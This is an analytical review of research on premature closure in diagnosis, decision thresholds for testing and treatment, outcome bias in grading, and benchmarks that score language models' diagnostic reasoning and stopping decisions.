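Most research has inferred premature closure from what a doctor failed to write down. In *Premature closure underlies bias in medical diagnosis in students*, Al Essa, Schmidt and colleagues (2026) tried to observe it through reading time. They asked 58 fourth-year medical students in the United Arab Emirates to diagnose 12 written cases based on real patients. Each student saw four cases without a distracting detail, four with one at the beginning and four with one at the end. One such detail was that a man with cirrhosis had undergone surgery for prostate cancer five years earlier, which could tempt a student to diagnose a recurrence. The history, examination and laboratory results appeared on separate screens, and the software recorded how long students spent on each.

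The researchers reasoned that students would read the case faster if the detail made them settle on a diagnosis early, and more slowly if it made them consider two competing diagnoses.

| | No distracting detail | Detail at the beginning | Detail at the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy, from 0 to 1 | 0.27 | 0.11 | 0.17 |
| Share of answers with an error that the detail suggests | 0.13 | 0.33 | 0.30 |
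| Reading time per word, in seconds | 0.49 | 0.44 | 0.46 |

An early detail cut accuracy by more than half and reading time by about 11%, or roughly five seconds per hundred words. Students also hurried through the physical examination, which came after the screen with the detail, as one would expect if they had already made up their minds. A late detail misled them almost as often, but it came when there was little left to skip, and reading time did not differ significantly from the ordinary version. Biasing information can therefore produce a wrong diagnosis even when the student has read everything at a normal pace.

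The 2026 paper *Clarifying the muddle* counts premature closure among the cognitive biases, as many writers do. Al Essa and colleagues disagree. They think the misleading detail suggests a diagnosis, the student becomes confident in it, and closure follows from that confidence. If they are right, a verifier that flags only the line where the author stops misses the earlier fault, in the line that gave the old cancer or the D-dimer too much weight.

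The experiment does not prove that account. The researchers acknowledge that faster reading also fits confirmation bias, since students may have skimmed the later screens for support. They also told students to work as quickly as possible and that the first impression is often correct, which encouraged them to settle on a diagnosis early. And the students were right only about a quarter of the time even without a distracting detail, so experienced doctors might behave differently.

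### Biased thinking or missing knowledge?

Researchers agree that doctors often stop too soon but disagree about why. They often distinguish System 1 (fast, intuitive recognition) from System 2 (slow, deliberate analysis). Pat Croskerry, an emergency physician at Dalhousie University in Canada, holds that biases, mostly in fast thinking, keep doctors from using what they know. Geoff Norman of McMaster University, also in Canada, and his collaborators conclude in *Dual process models of clinical reasoning* (Norman, Pelaccia and colleagues, 2024) that errors arise in both systems and come from "lack of access to the appropriate knowledge", not from faulty processing.

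*A Cognitive Autopsy Approach Towards Explaining Diagnostic Failure* (Croskerry and Campbell, 2021) supports the bias view. Croskerry and Campbell analysed 30 serious misdiagnoses from two emergency departments, with help from the doctors involved, and identified biases on 168 occasions, between five and six per case. Anchoring was the most common, with 16 instances, and usually came first. Premature closure appeared 10 times and tended to come later. They found definite gaps in knowledge in only five cases. In one, a trainee seemed not to know that a normal chest X-ray does not rule out a pulmonary embolism.

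These counts are weaker evidence than they look. Like Graber and colleagues, Croskerry and Campbell selected cases that had gone wrong, and reviewers who know how a case ended are prone to hindsight bias. Croskerry and Campbell call every bias they found only "probable", because biases leave no physical trace. But they defend the method, arguing that people also learn from experience through hindsight and that it need not distort their view of the past.

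On the knowledge view, what looks like premature closure may be a lack of knowledge. A doctor who has never learned that a disease can present in a certain way has no alternative to consider, and so appears to have stopped too soon. Braun, Zwaan and colleagues (2017), in *Diagnostic errors by medical students*, found results that fit this explanation. 88 students in Munich each worked through eight cases of breathlessness, and 304 of their 704 diagnoses were wrong. The researchers attributed 24% of the errors to poor skills, such as misreading an X-ray, 16% to inadequate knowledge and 10% to premature closure. But they counted confirmation bias as part of premature closure, and students probably have larger gaps in their knowledge than doctors.

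Part of the disagreement is over what counts as a lack of knowledge. A doctor might be able to describe pneumonia in detail but never think of it while treating a breathless patient who has it. Croskerry and Campbell treat such a case as a failure to apply knowledge, and blame bias. Norman and colleagues speak of a lack of *access* to knowledge, which seems to cover the same case. The two sides could therefore agree on every fact about this doctor and still classify the error differently.

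An experiment can avoid some of this difficulty by measuring knowledge separately. In *Specific Disease Knowledge as Predictor of Susceptibility to Availability Bias*, Mamede, Goeijenbier and colleagues (2020) studied 62 trainee doctors in Rotterdam. The trainees first read cases of certain diseases, then diagnosed eight new cases. Four of these resembled the diseases they had just seen but had a different cause, which was meant to induce availability bias, the tendency to favour whatever comes easily to mind. The trainees then took a rapid test of which findings belong to which disease, and the researchers divided them into two equal groups by how well they knew the findings that separate look-alike diseases.

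On the four cases designed to mislead, the less knowledgeable trainees fell for the look-alike an average of 0.97 times and the more knowledgeable 0.35 times. On the other four cases, the groups hardly differed, at 0.61 and 0.52. Both groups spent about 80 seconds on each misleading case, so the more knowledgeable trainees did not succeed by thinking for longer. These results support the knowledge view, but the researchers randomised which diseases the trainees saw first, not how much they knew, so some other quality of the more knowledgeable trainees might explain the difference. The less knowledgeable group's rise from 0.61 to 0.97 also narrowly missed statistical significance.

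Trainees in both groups took slightly longer over the misleading cases, whereas the students in Al Essa and colleagues' study read faster when the misleading detail came early. The studies differed in the type of bias and in the participants' experience, and either might explain the different results. The time a person spends on a case is therefore not a reliable sign of whether they settled on a diagnosis too soon, and a verifier should not treat a long chain of reasoning as proof that the reasoner kept an open mind.

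### Whether reflection or training helps

If biased thinking is the main problem, teaching doctors to notice and correct it should reduce errors. In *Review of the Basics of Cognitive Error in Emergency Medicine*, Hartigan, Brooks and colleagues (2020) explain that this "debiasing" requires doctors to stay aware of their own thinking, recognise situations where mistakes are likely and use strategies to avoid them.

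Reviewers interpret the results differently. Ginsburg (2025), in *Cognitive Errors and Debiasing*, calls the research mixed but says it tends to show a benefit. Pelaccia, Sherbino, Norman and colleagues (2025) say that research into diagnostic reasoning does not support teaching emergency trainees to correct biases by analysis. The 2026 review *Augmentation or erosion?* finds that biases and knowledge gaps contribute to diagnostic failure to a comparable degree, and that interventions aimed only at debiasing have had inconsistent results. *10 tips for clinical educators in designing and delivering learning experiences* (2026) cites a more favourable study, in which final-year students who had learned about biases did better than a comparison group on five cases. However, the designers had built common biases into those cases, so the result may not carry over to real patients.

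Reviewing a first impression has produced larger gains. In *Experienced physicians benefit from analyzing initial diagnostic hypotheses*, Bass, Geddes and colleagues (2013) gave nine kidney specialists and six trainees the opening complaint and some background for ten cases and asked for an initial diagnosis. The doctors then received the rest of the findings and were told to check their first diagnosis against them. Accuracy rose from 31% to 66% among the specialists and from 40% to 70% among the trainees, and far more diagnoses changed from wrong to right than from right to wrong.

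The new findings may explain much of this improvement. The study had no comparison group that received the findings without the instructions, so it cannot separate the effect of reflection from the effect of more evidence. It shows more clearly how much less accurate these doctors would have been if they had stopped at the opening complaint. About a third of the final diagnoses were still wrong, although the cases contained enough information to get them right.

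The review *Educational strategies in the health professions to mitigate cognitive and implicit bias* (2023) describes an experiment on dengue fever in which reflecting on unchanged evidence did not always correct errors caused by availability bias. Mamede and colleagues suggest this is because reflection helps only doctors who know which findings to look for. They also cite their own earlier experiment, in which teaching doctors more about the diseases made them less susceptible to bias. On balance, the evidence favours teaching the differences between look-alike diseases over teaching the names of biases, but much of it comes from one circle of researchers and nearly all of it from written cases.

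### What each view asks of a verifier

On Croskerry's view, a verifier should judge the reasoning process by whether the author named other explanations, looked for evidence against the favoured one, and changed the estimate when new findings came in. A verifier can check much of this with little medical knowledge. But an author can pass the check with a token list, such as "pneumonia and heart failure are also possible", and then ignore both.

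On Norman's view, the verifier also needs medical knowledge. Faulting the step "the D-dimer is positive, so this is an embolism" requires knowing how often people without clots test positive. Faulting a step for neglecting an alternative requires knowing which findings would distinguish that alternative from an embolism. If the verifier lacked the same knowledge that the step's author lacked, it would pass the step, however carefully it checked for signs of bias.

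The two verifiers would also correct the step differently. One would tell the author to consider other causes before deciding, while the other would supply the missing fact that, in this example, 60 of every 100 patients without a clot also test positive.

A verifier doesn't have to settle the dispute between Croskerry and Norman to mark a step. In the Munich study, one student diagnosed a pulmonary embolism from the patient's risk factors, youth and sudden symptoms, but the patient was hyperventilating. A verifier following Croskerry would fail the explanation because it considers no other diagnosis, and one following Norman would fail it because it cites no finding that separates an embolism from hyperventilation. Both would still have to fail it if the patient had turned out to have a clot.

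## When does the evidence justify settling on a diagnosis?

Doctors have to stop investigating at some point, so a verifier that faults them for stopping too soon also needs a rule for when stopping is right. That rule can't be a single probability that applies to every diagnosis. According to *Piloting a new method to estimate action thresholds in medicine*, clinicians may treat malaria when it is not very probable, because it can kill quickly, but want near certainty before starting chemotherapy for a suspicious lung lesion.

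### The treatment threshold

In 1975, the physicians Pauker and Kassirer introduced the treatment threshold, the probability of disease above which a doctor who can do no more tests should treat. It depends on two quantities, as Djulbegovic, Hozo and colleagues explain in *The threshold model revisited* (2018). The benefit, B, is how much better off a patient with the disease is with treatment than without it. The harm, H, is how much worse off a patient without the disease is with treatment than without it. If the probability of disease is p, treatment gains p × B on average and loses (1 − p) × H. The gain is larger than the loss when

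p > H / (H + B)

The treatment for the breathless patient is an anticoagulant, a drug that prevents clotting and can cause bleeding. Suppose that it does 1 unit of harm to someone without a clot and 9 units of good to someone with one. The threshold for treatment is then a clot probability of 1 / (1 + 9), or 10%. At 22%, treatment produces an average net benefit of 0.22 × 9 − 0.78 × 1 = 1.2 units, even though 78 of every 100 such patients have no clot.

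The threshold also depends on what the patient cares about, and Djulbegovic and colleagues add a weight for this. If this patient minds bleeding three times as much as the figures assume, H rises from 1 to 3. B falls from 9 to 7, because patients with a clot can bleed too. The threshold becomes 3 / (3 + 7), or 30%, so treating at 22% is no longer justified. Djulbegovic and colleagues also warn against counting the same event twice. A clot can't be both the disease that p refers to and the bad outcome that treatment prevents, so harm and benefit should be measured here in something else, such as deaths.

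Doctors' treatment thresholds can be far from the calculated ones. de Rooij, Lynen and colleagues (2023), in *The therapeutic threshold in clinical decision-making for TB*, reviewed five studies of tuberculosis. Calculations put the threshold at around 2–3%, but most doctors said they would not treat a patient whose probability of having the disease was below 20–50%. One possible reason is that doctors give more weight to harm they cause than to harm they fail to prevent. They also adjust the threshold to the patient's condition. In a study of hospital patients with HIV and possible tuberculosis outside the brain, the doctors' decisions implied a threshold of about 80% for stable patients and 3.4% for unstable ones. A verifier that grades a decision to treat therefore has to state the harms and benefits it assumes, so that others can inspect the values behind its verdict.

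### Acting on a diagnosis without asserting it

Reaching the treatment threshold justifies treating the patient, but it doesn't justify stating that the patient has the disease. *From pre-test and post-test probabilities to medical decision making* explains that a probability expresses a belief about the patient's disease, while a decision also depends on costs and benefits. A safer anticoagulant would lower the treatment threshold, but it would not make it any more likely that the patient has an embolism.

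The doctor could instead write, "The chance of an embolism is about 22%, which justifies an anticoagulant while we wait for the scan." Both sentences lead to the same prescription, so a verifier that checked only the treatment would score them equally. The American Heart Association's advice for emergency doctors allows treatment before the scan in some cases. de Wit (2026), in *Top Take-Home Messages for the Emergency Physician*, writes that giving an anticoagulant before imaging may be beneficial if the scan is delayed, the suspected embolism is in one of the more severe categories and the risk of bleeding is low.

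Stating a diagnosis has consequences of its own. *Should Malaria Treatment Be Guided by a Point of Care Rapid Test?* extends the idea of a threshold to decisions such as telling a patient that they have an untreatable disease. Writing "embolism" in the record is also such a decision, because the next doctor may read it and stop looking for pneumonia. That harm doesn't depend on how safe the anticoagulant is, so the threshold for writing the diagnosis can be much higher than 10%.

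### What another test is worth

Treating at 22% is better than doing nothing, but the doctor can also order a CT scan. The table compares the three policies, counting 1 unit of loss for each unnecessary treatment and 9 for each untreated clot. As before, the scan has a sensitivity of 83% and a specificity of 96%.

| Per 10,000 patients at 22% | Treated without a clot | Clots left untreated | Total loss |
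|---|---|---|---|
| Treat nobody | 0 | 2,200 | 19,800 |
| Treat everybody | 7,800 | 0 | 7,800 |
| Scan, and treat those who test positive | 312 | 374 | 3,678 |

Compared with treating everybody, scanning reduces the loss by 4,122 units, or 0.41 per patient, which is the value of the scan's information. Scanning is the best choice as long as its radiation, contrast dye, delay and expense add less than 0.41 units of loss per patient.

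Foo and Chang (2026), in *Optimal Stopping in Sequential Clinical Prediction*, extend this comparison to a series of tests. Their method starts with the last available test and works backwards. At each stage, it compares the expected loss from acting now with the cost of the next test plus the expected loss from making the best decisions afterwards. They applied a simplified version, which looks only one test ahead, to four sets of patient records. Waiting for fuller information was sometimes worth it, but sometimes acting early was better, even where later predictions were more accurate. These conclusions depend on the costs they assigned to tests and errors.

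A test is worth ordering only if its result could change what the doctor does. In *The threshold approach to clinical decision making* (1980), Pauker and Kassirer derived two further thresholds, between which a doctor should test. Below the lower one, the doctor should withhold treatment, and above the upper one, the doctor should treat without testing. de Rooij and colleagues give simplified formulas for these limits:

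lower limit = (1 − specificity) × H / [(1 − specificity) × H + sensitivity × B]

upper limit = specificity × H / [specificity × H + (1 − sensitivity) × B]

For the scan, these limits are 0.5% and 39%. Below 0.5%, even a positive scan would leave the probability of an embolism under the 10% treatment threshold. Above 39%, even a negative scan would leave it over the threshold. The formulas ignore the cost of the test. If the scan cost 0.1 units, the limits would narrow to 1.9% and 35%.

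They also treat every result as simply positive or negative. *The Undertesting Bias in Clinical Decision Making* (Mungan) shows that this leads to too little testing when the result is a number. A D-dimer just over the cut-off and one ten times higher are both "positive", but the higher one is stronger evidence.

### Closing too early and closing too late

Suppose an X-ray then shows pneumonia, which lowers the probability of an embolism from 22% to about 9%, as calculated earlier. The doctor can start treating the pneumonia. On these figures, an anticoagulant is no longer justified, but the scan is, because 9% is well inside the range where its result matters. The scan is now worth about 0.6 units, more than it was at 22%, because 9% is closer to the treatment threshold. A doctor who reasoned that "the X-ray explains the breathlessness, so no scan is needed" would be settling on a diagnosis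 too early, even though pneumonia is probably the right one. The duty to exclude a dangerous alternative requires only making it improbable enough that further testing would do more harm than good.

Suppose instead that the scan is positive, which raises the probability from 22% to about 85%. A negative second scan would lower it only to 51%, even if the two scans' errors were unrelated. That is still far above the 10% treatment threshold, so the patient would receive the anticoagulant whatever the second scan showed. Because a second scan would add some cost without changing the treatment, a verifier should mark "repeat the scan before treating, to be certain" as settling on a diagnosis too late.

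| What the doctor knows | Step | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Positive D-dimer (22%), scan available | "This is an embolism, so no scan is needed." | Too early |
| Positive D-dimer (22%), scan delayed, low bleeding risk | "Start an anticoagulant now and scan when possible." | Sound |
| Pneumonia also found (9%) | "The pneumonia explains everything." | Too early |
| Positive scan (85%) | "Repeat the scan before treating." | Too late |

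The full American guideline, *Guideline for the Evaluation and Management of Acute Pulmonary Embolism* (Creager, Barnes and colleagues, 2026), has similar stopping rules. It accepts a positive CT scan as sufficient for the diagnosis and advises against following a negative one with an ultrasound of the leg veins. The illustrative figures support the second rule less clearly, since a negative scan leaves a 5% chance of embolism, and at that level an accurate second test could still change the treatment. The guideline relies instead on a randomised trial in which adding leg ultrasound did not change how often doctors diagnosed an embolism or how often clots recurred within three months. Perhaps the scan mostly misses small clots that do little harm, in which case 9 units overstates the harm of missing one.

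A stopping rule can also depend on beliefs alone, regardless of consequences. The system in *Timely Clinical Diagnosis through Active Test Selection* (2025) stops testing when the expected change in its probabilities from the next result is negligible. At a cautious setting, it averaged fewer than two tests per patient in nearly every comparison. But such a rule could still lead to the second scan, which might move the probability from 85% to 51% without changing the treatment.

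Some doctors test too much because they find uncertainty uncomfortable. The review *Diagnostic Excellence, Imaging Stewardship, and Re-establishing the Value Proposition in Radiology* reports that doctors who tolerate uncertainty least order a larger share of low-value tests. It quotes a 1989 paper by Kassirer, who wrote that "absolute certainty in diagnosis is unattainable" and that the doctor's task is to reduce uncertainty enough to choose a treatment.

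Further tests can also make a diagnosis worse. In *Safe to Stop?*, Wu and Rus (2026) had a small language model diagnose emergency patients with abdominal pain from hospital records. It was wrong in 28.3% of cases with only the patient's history and in 34.3% with every available result. I. J. Good's proof that free evidence cannot make the best decision worse assumes that the reasoner uses the evidence correctly, which this model evidently did not. Wu and Rus then added a controller that could stop, continue or refer the case to a person. With the controller, the model answered 78.8% of cases with an error rate of 16.9%, using an average of 0.68 tests. Deciding for itself when to stop, it answered every case with an error rate of 30.8%, using an average of 1.53 tests. Some of the improvement comes from referring difficult cases, and Wu and Rus call the results exploratory because they had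 seen the evaluation answers during earlier development.

*Do LLMs Value the Right Evidence?* (Feng, Lu and colleagues, 2026) scores diagnosing too early and diagnosing too late as separate errors. Its benchmark presents 1,050 published cases one finding at a time, and after each finding the model must either wait or give a final diagnosis. Three language models marked the earliest point at which the findings ruled out all but one of ten candidate diagnoses, and the team kept only the cases on which all three agreed. Claude Opus 4.8 gave a diagnosis before that point in 11.3% of cases and never gave one in 59.8%. A test that counted only early diagnoses would have made it look cautious. However, the marked point depends only on the evidence, so the benchmark applies the same standard whether a disease is harmless or deadly.

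### A checklist for each disease

Cao and Chen (2026), in *VeriDx*, take a different approach, which uses no probabilities. In their system, naming a disease creates obligations, and a diagnosis is justified once the reasoning has met them. The obligations for each disease are in a profile, which a language model extracts from a collection of 2,563 guidelines and reference documents on lung disease. A profile lists:

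- the core features of the disease and the findings that support it;
- the findings that count against it;
- the conditions that resemble it;
- the information and tests needed to tell them apart;
- the conditions for closing the case.

The system tests language models on 188 complex respiratory cases, each in three stages. The model first receives only the patient's initial presentation, lists possible diagnoses and orders tests. It then receives the results of only the tests it ordered and revises its lists of diagnoses and tests. After receiving later evidence, it gives a final diagnosis, the reasons for it and a treatment plan.

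After each of the first two stages, VeriDx matches every disease the model has named to a profile and labels each obligation as satisfied, unresolved or violated. The breathless patient's case might produce these labels if the model diagnosed an embolism right after the blood test.

| Obligation for an embolism | State of the case | Label |
|---|---|---|
| Supporting evidence | The D-dimer is raised. | Satisfied |
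| Critical test | Nobody has done a scan. | Unresolved |
| Similar conditions | Nobody has checked for pneumonia or heart failure. | Unresolved |
| Closure condition | The model has declared an embolism without a scan. | Violated |

VeriDx never counts missing information as negative. In the patient's case, treating a missing scan as a negative one would wrongly lower the probability of an embolism from 22% to 5%.

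VeriDx can then revise the model's answer only by removing a diagnosis if there is explicit evidence against it, adding a similar condition or a test that the model left out, or delaying closure while obligations remain unresolved. These changes can correct a model that stops too soon, but none of them brings closure forward, so they can't correct a model that keeps testing after a positive scan. The evaluation still records excessive testing as a safety event.

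### What the closure check adds

Cao and Chen tested the parts of VeriDx by removing them one at a time. The table gives scores on a scale from 0 to 1 for OpenAI's GPT-5.5, which was also given the patients' medical images.

| | Revising the diagnosis | Planning tests | Final diagnosis |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 alone | 0.30 | 0.24 | 0.60 |
| VeriDx without disease profiles | 0.36 | 0.33 | 0.62 |
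| VeriDx without the closure check | 0.50 | 0.46 | 0.65 |
| Full VeriDx | 0.68 | 0.64 | 0.71 |
| Full VeriDx with profiles written by specialists | 0.71 | 0.66 | 0.72 |

Without the closure check, the score for revising the diagnosis falls from 0.68 to 0.50 and the score for planning tests from 0.64 to 0.46. Cao and Chen attribute this to models stopping before they have gathered enough evidence. The score for the final diagnosis falls less, from 0.71 to 0.65. The check's large effect on the first two scores is partly due to how they are measured, because VeriDx adds tests and alternatives that guidelines call for, and the scoring checks for those that specialists listed. The final diagnosis is a more independent measure, and the check does improve it. But these are difficult cases in which delay is often wise, so the experiment does not show that the check would stop at the right time with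 ordinary patients.

The profiles seem reasonably sound, since replacing them with ones written by specialists raised the scores by only 0.01 to 0.03. A greater weakness is that language models also extract the claims, check the obligations and score the results. If they misread a negated finding, the error can pass through every later stage. Cao and Chen have also tested the system only in respiratory medicine, which has many guidelines.

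Working through the stages without VeriDx, the small and much older model Qwen2.5-14B had an accuracy of 0.56, while GPT-5.5 had 0.30 and Claude Opus 4.6 had 0.29. Within the Qwen2.5 family, accuracy fell as the models grew, to 0.43 for the largest. The small model is unlikely to be the better diagnostician, since GPT-5.5 scored 0.88 and Qwen2.5-14B 0.82 when specialists supplied the earlier lists of diagnoses and tests. A more plausible explanation is that the scoring penalises long answers. GPT-5.5 found slightly more of the correct items, 0.64 against 0.62, but scored much lower on a measure that also penalises wrong ones, 0.39 against 0.56. Cao and Chen note that models often list too many possible diagnoses. If that is the cause, the accuracy figures partly reflect a penalty for keeping alternatives open, and they are a poor guide to which model reasons better.

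### Can a checklist replace the probabilities?

The PERC rule is a checklist for embolism that requires no arithmetic at the bedside. It has eight items, including an age under 50, a pulse under 100 and no previous clot. A patient who meets all eight needs no further tests, including a D-dimer. But Creager and colleagues apply the rule only if the doctor first judges the probability of an embolism to be below 15%, so the breathless patient, at exactly 15%, would not qualify.

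The PERC rule was also based on a target probability. According to *PERC rule to exclude the diagnosis of pulmonary embolism*, researchers used Pauker and Kassirer's method to calculate that testing does more harm than good when the probability of an embolism is below 1.8%, because a positive D-dimer would lead to a scan. In the original study, 1.4% of the low-risk patients who met all eight criteria had an embolism, with a margin of error from 0.5% to 3%. Doctors could use the checklist instead of calculating a probability because researchers had already calculated the threshold and measured the rate of embolism in similar patients.

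VeriDx doesn't attach such numbers to its obligations. It gives an unresolved alternative with a probability of 30% the same label as one with a probability of 0.1%, and a doctor who had to resolve every item would never finish testing. Doctors can use the threshold model to prioritize the obligations, meeting one when the result could change the treatment and the information is worth more than the test costs.

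Probabilities also leave a gap, because a doctor who never thinks of heart failure will not estimate its probability. A profile that lists heart failure among the conditions resembling an embolism would prompt the doctor to consider it. For most diagnoses, nobody has measured how well a checklist performs, so a verifier needs the checklist to find what the author left out and at least rough probabilities to judge whether the omission matters.

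## How can a step be graded when experts disagree?

Steps that depend on judgment are usually graded against the opinions of experienced doctors, who often disagree. Some of the disagreement arises because graders know how the case ended. Hiding the outcome prevents that, but doctors still disagree about some steps. The script concordance test, used in medical education, accounts for this by giving partial credit to answers that only a minority of experts would choose.

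### One decision, two endings

Baron and Hershey (1988), in *Outcome bias in decision evaluation*, asked 20 students to rate 15 medical decisions from −3 (incorrect and inexcusable) to +3 (clearly correct, with the opposite decision inexcusable). In one case, chest pain had forced a 55-year-old man to stop working. A bypass operation would relieve the pain and raise his life expectancy from 65 to 70, but 8% of patients die from the operation. His physician decided to operate. The students gave this decision an average rating of 0.85 when the man survived and −0.05 when he died, although the descriptions were otherwise identical.

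Across seven such pairs, success raised the average rating by 0.70 points. Every student rated both versions of each case, and many said they had remembered their first answer and repeated it, so the experiment probably understates the effect. The participants Baron and Hershey asked said that outcomes should not count, yet their ratings varied with the outcome. Aiyer, Kam and colleagues repeated the experiment with 692 people online in *Outcomes Affect Evaluations of Decision Quality* (2023), and outcomes affected ratings again.

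Baron and Hershey call it outcome bias when the result of a decision changes a grader's opinion of it, even though the grader already knows everything relevant that the decision-maker knew. Hindsight bias is a different error, in which people who know the result overestimate how probable it looked beforehand. Suppose a senior doctor grades the breathless patient's notes after a scan has confirmed a clot. Hindsight bias might make the doctor think the earlier evidence put the probability of an embolism above 22%. Outcome bias might make the same doctor accept the 22% but still grade "the D-dimer is positive, so this is an embolism" too leniently because the conclusion turned out to be true.

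Outcomes are sometimes legitimate evidence about a decision. If a grader doesn't know what the decision-maker knew, a bad result is a reason to suspect there were warning signs. A long series of results can also show that someone's probabilities were wrong. But neither is a reason to mark down one step because of one result when the grader has the full record.

### Doctors grading doctors

Medical training does not remove the bias. In *Effect of outcome on physician judgments of appropriateness of care*, Caplan, Posner and Cheney (1991) took 21 cases of injury under anaesthesia and wrote a second version of each, changing only whether the injury was temporary or permanent. They asked 112 practising anaesthesiologists whether the care was appropriate. Making the injury permanent lowered the share of "appropriate" ratings by 31 percentage points, and making it temporary raised the share by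 28.

Neither of these studies included graders who didn't know the outcome, so they can't show whether good outcomes raise grades or bad ones lower them. *Using case vignettes to study the presence of outcome, hindsight* (Plaum, Visser and colleagues, 2024) included such a group. The researchers randomly assigned 191 Dutch doctors, mostly emergency physicians, to read each of four cases with a good outcome, a bad outcome or none. The table gives the percentage who rated the care adequate in three of the cases and the quality of care each case was meant to represent.

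| Case and intended quality | Bad outcome | No outcome | Good outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Abdominal pain, good | 44% | 84% | 88% |
| Injury, below average | 9% | 31% | 43% |
| Chest pain, poor | 5% | 8% | 24% |

For abdominal pain, a bad outcome roughly halved approval of care that most doctors would otherwise have accepted. For chest pain, a good outcome tripled approval of poor care. In the fourth case, a headache treated with excellent care, the outcome made no significant difference. Plaum and colleagues also found hindsight bias. Doctors who read that the patient with abdominal pain had done badly put the chance of a bad outcome at 32%, while those told no outcome put it at 15%.

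A good outcome can hide premature closure. van Sassen, Mamede and colleagues (2025), in *Does Knowledge of Clinical Case Outcome Influence Supervisor Evaluation*, gave six cases to 62 doctors, nearly all of them supervisors of trainee general practitioners. In one case, a trainee treats a breathless patient for pneumonia without considering or testing for a pulmonary embolism. The patient recovers in one version and deteriorates from an undiagnosed clot in the other. Across the six cases, the doctors gave the trainees an average of 6.26 out of 10 after a good outcome and 5.25 after a bad one. The Dutch pass mark is 6, so the same oversights received a passing grade on average only when the outcome was good.

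Outcomes also affect the faults graders report. In *Is bias in the eye of the beholder?*, Zwaan, Monteiro and colleagues (2017) asked 37 physicians to read eight cases and pick out the cognitive biases in each from a list. The physicians reported an average of 1.75 biases when the ending implied a correct diagnosis and 3.45 when it implied a wrong one. They also disagreed about which biases were present, with agreement scores between 0.000 and 0.044. Geoff Norman, who attributes diagnostic errors to missing knowledge, co-wrote the paper, and its result weakens the case against that view. Croskerry and Campbell knew how their cases had ended, and other reviewers might have listed quite different biases.

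Graders agree more when they look for specified contents in a written note. *A rubric landscape for evaluating clinical reasoning in large language models* (Jiang, Ibrahim and Teo, 2026) describes IDEA, a tool for scoring how well trainees write down their reasoning, including the alternatives they considered. Agreement between its raters was moderate, at 0.53 to 0.64 on a scale where 1 is perfect, and reached 0.84 with a revised version. These figures come from different studies than Zwaan and colleagues' and use a different statistic, but they suggest that graders can answer "does the note name an alternative?" more reliably than "was the author anchored?"

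### Hiding the outcome

In practice, whoever grades the step should not know the outcome. AHRQ PSNet, a US government patient-safety site, gives the same advice for classifying diagnostic mistakes, whether the outcome was good or bad.

Asking graders to concentrate on the reasoning is not enough to remove the influence of the outcome. In van Sassen and colleagues' study, 97% of the supervisors' comments already concerned the process, not the result, yet the comments were more negative after a bad outcome. The supervisors scored each trainee again after writing their comments, and the scores did not change significantly.

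In a written chain of reasoning, later lines can reveal the outcome too. A grader judging the inference from the D-dimer should therefore see the record only up to that point, without the scan result or the final diagnosis. Showing labellers the correct final answer, as Lightman and colleagues did, does little harm in mathematics, where a step's validity doesn't depend on luck, but in medicine it would encourage outcome bias. A verifier trained on the resulting labels could learn to give lucky guesses high scores.

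### Grading one update against a panel

The script concordance test grades a single change of belief. Each question describes a patient, proposes a hypothesis and adds a new finding. The test-taker rates how the finding changes the likelihood of the hypothesis, from −2 (much less likely) through 0 (no change) to +2 (much more likely). *Script Concordance Tests* (Fournier, Demeester and Charlin, 2008) explains that the test is meant for ambiguous situations and that the score reflects agreement with a panel of experts.

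For the breathless patient, the hypothesis could be a pulmonary embolism and the new finding a positive D-dimer. Suppose 12 of 20 experts choose +1, 6 choose 0 and 2 choose +2. Each answer's credit is the number of experts who chose it divided by the number who chose the most popular answer, so +1 earns full credit, 0 earns half and +2 earns a sixth.

| Answer | Experts who chose it | Credit |
|---|---|---|
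| −2 or −1 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 6 | 6 / 12 = 0.5 |
| +1 | 12 | 12 / 12 = 1 |
| +2 | 2 | 2 / 12 = 0.17 |

The experts would average only 0.77 on this question, because eight of them disagree with the majority. A score well below 1 can therefore be good.

This scoring distinguishes a mild misjudgment from a gross one, which a label of "correct" or "incorrect" can't do. It also doesn't require anyone to agree on the patient's starting probability, because doctors rate only the change. For the same reason, the test misses some serious errors. A doctor who answers +1 gets full credit whether they now put the chance of an embolism at 22% or at 80%.

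### How language models scored

In 2025, McCoy and colleagues published a benchmark of 750 such questions in the journal *NEJM AI*. According to PcMED Project's *Do LLMs Reason as Well as Attending Physicians?*, they compared ten language models with 1,070 medical students, 193 residents (doctors in specialist training) and 300 attending physicians (fully trained specialists). OpenAI's o3 scored highest, at 67.8%, followed by its GPT-4o at 63.9%, while its o1-preview scored 58.2%. DeepSeek R1 scored 55.5% and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro Preview 52.1%. Models trained to reason at length matched or beat students on several of the examinations but fell short of senior residents and attending physicians.

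Jiang and colleagues report that the models chose −2 and +2 too often and 0 too rarely. On the D-dimer question, a model with this tendency would choose +2 and score 0.17, even though it had the direction right. Jiang and colleagues suggest that training models to reason step by step may lead them to commit to an answer too early. The scores only partly support this. GPT-4o, which doesn't reason at length before answering, scored higher than three models that do, but lower than o3, which also does.

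*ER-Reason* (Mehandru, Garg and colleagues, 2025) includes 787 questions based on 194 real emergency cases. The model receives findings in sequence and updates its assessment of three to five competing diagnoses. Two emergency physicians answered each question independently, and a third settled their disagreements. The first two gave exactly the same score only 52.6% of the time.

With a single agreed answer per question, Mehandru and colleagues could not give credit in proportion to a panel's votes. They instead used a penalty that grows with distance: a quarter for being one point away on the scale, up to 1 for answering +2 when the physicians said −2. They then corrected for chance:

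κ = 1 − (average penalty observed) / (average penalty expected by chance)

A κ of 1 means perfect agreement with the physicians, and 0 means no more agreement than chance. The eight models scored between 0.54 and 0.69. Reasoning at length made no significant difference to GPT-5.2, which scored 0.676 with it and 0.677 without. The two physicians' rankings of the diagnoses at the end of a case had a correlation of 0.77 with each other, while the best model's ranking had a correlation of 0.63 with the agreed ranking. These are no longer the leading models, so newer ones may come closer.

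When GPT-5.2 also received a physician's explanation of each finding, its κ rose to about 0.80. That could mean the model had the medical knowledge but struggled to apply it. However, some explanations nearly gave the answer away, such as one stating which diagnosis was now least likely.

The results also give only mixed support to the idea that longer reasoning makes models overreact. Claude Sonnet 4.5 changed its view of a diagnosis 418 times without extended reasoning and 737 times with it, while GPT-5.2's count fell slightly, from 354 to 323. These counts cover changes of any size, so they don't show how often either model chose an extreme answer.

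### Can the panel be wrong?

An obvious criticism of the script concordance test is that a panel's agreement doesn't make an answer correct. A positive D-dimer does make an embolism more likely, so the six experts who answered 0 were strictly wrong, but anyone who agrees with them earns half credit. A whole panel can also share a mistake. If 12 of the 20 experts had overestimated the effect of the result, as doctors often do, and chosen +2, that answer would have earned full credit.

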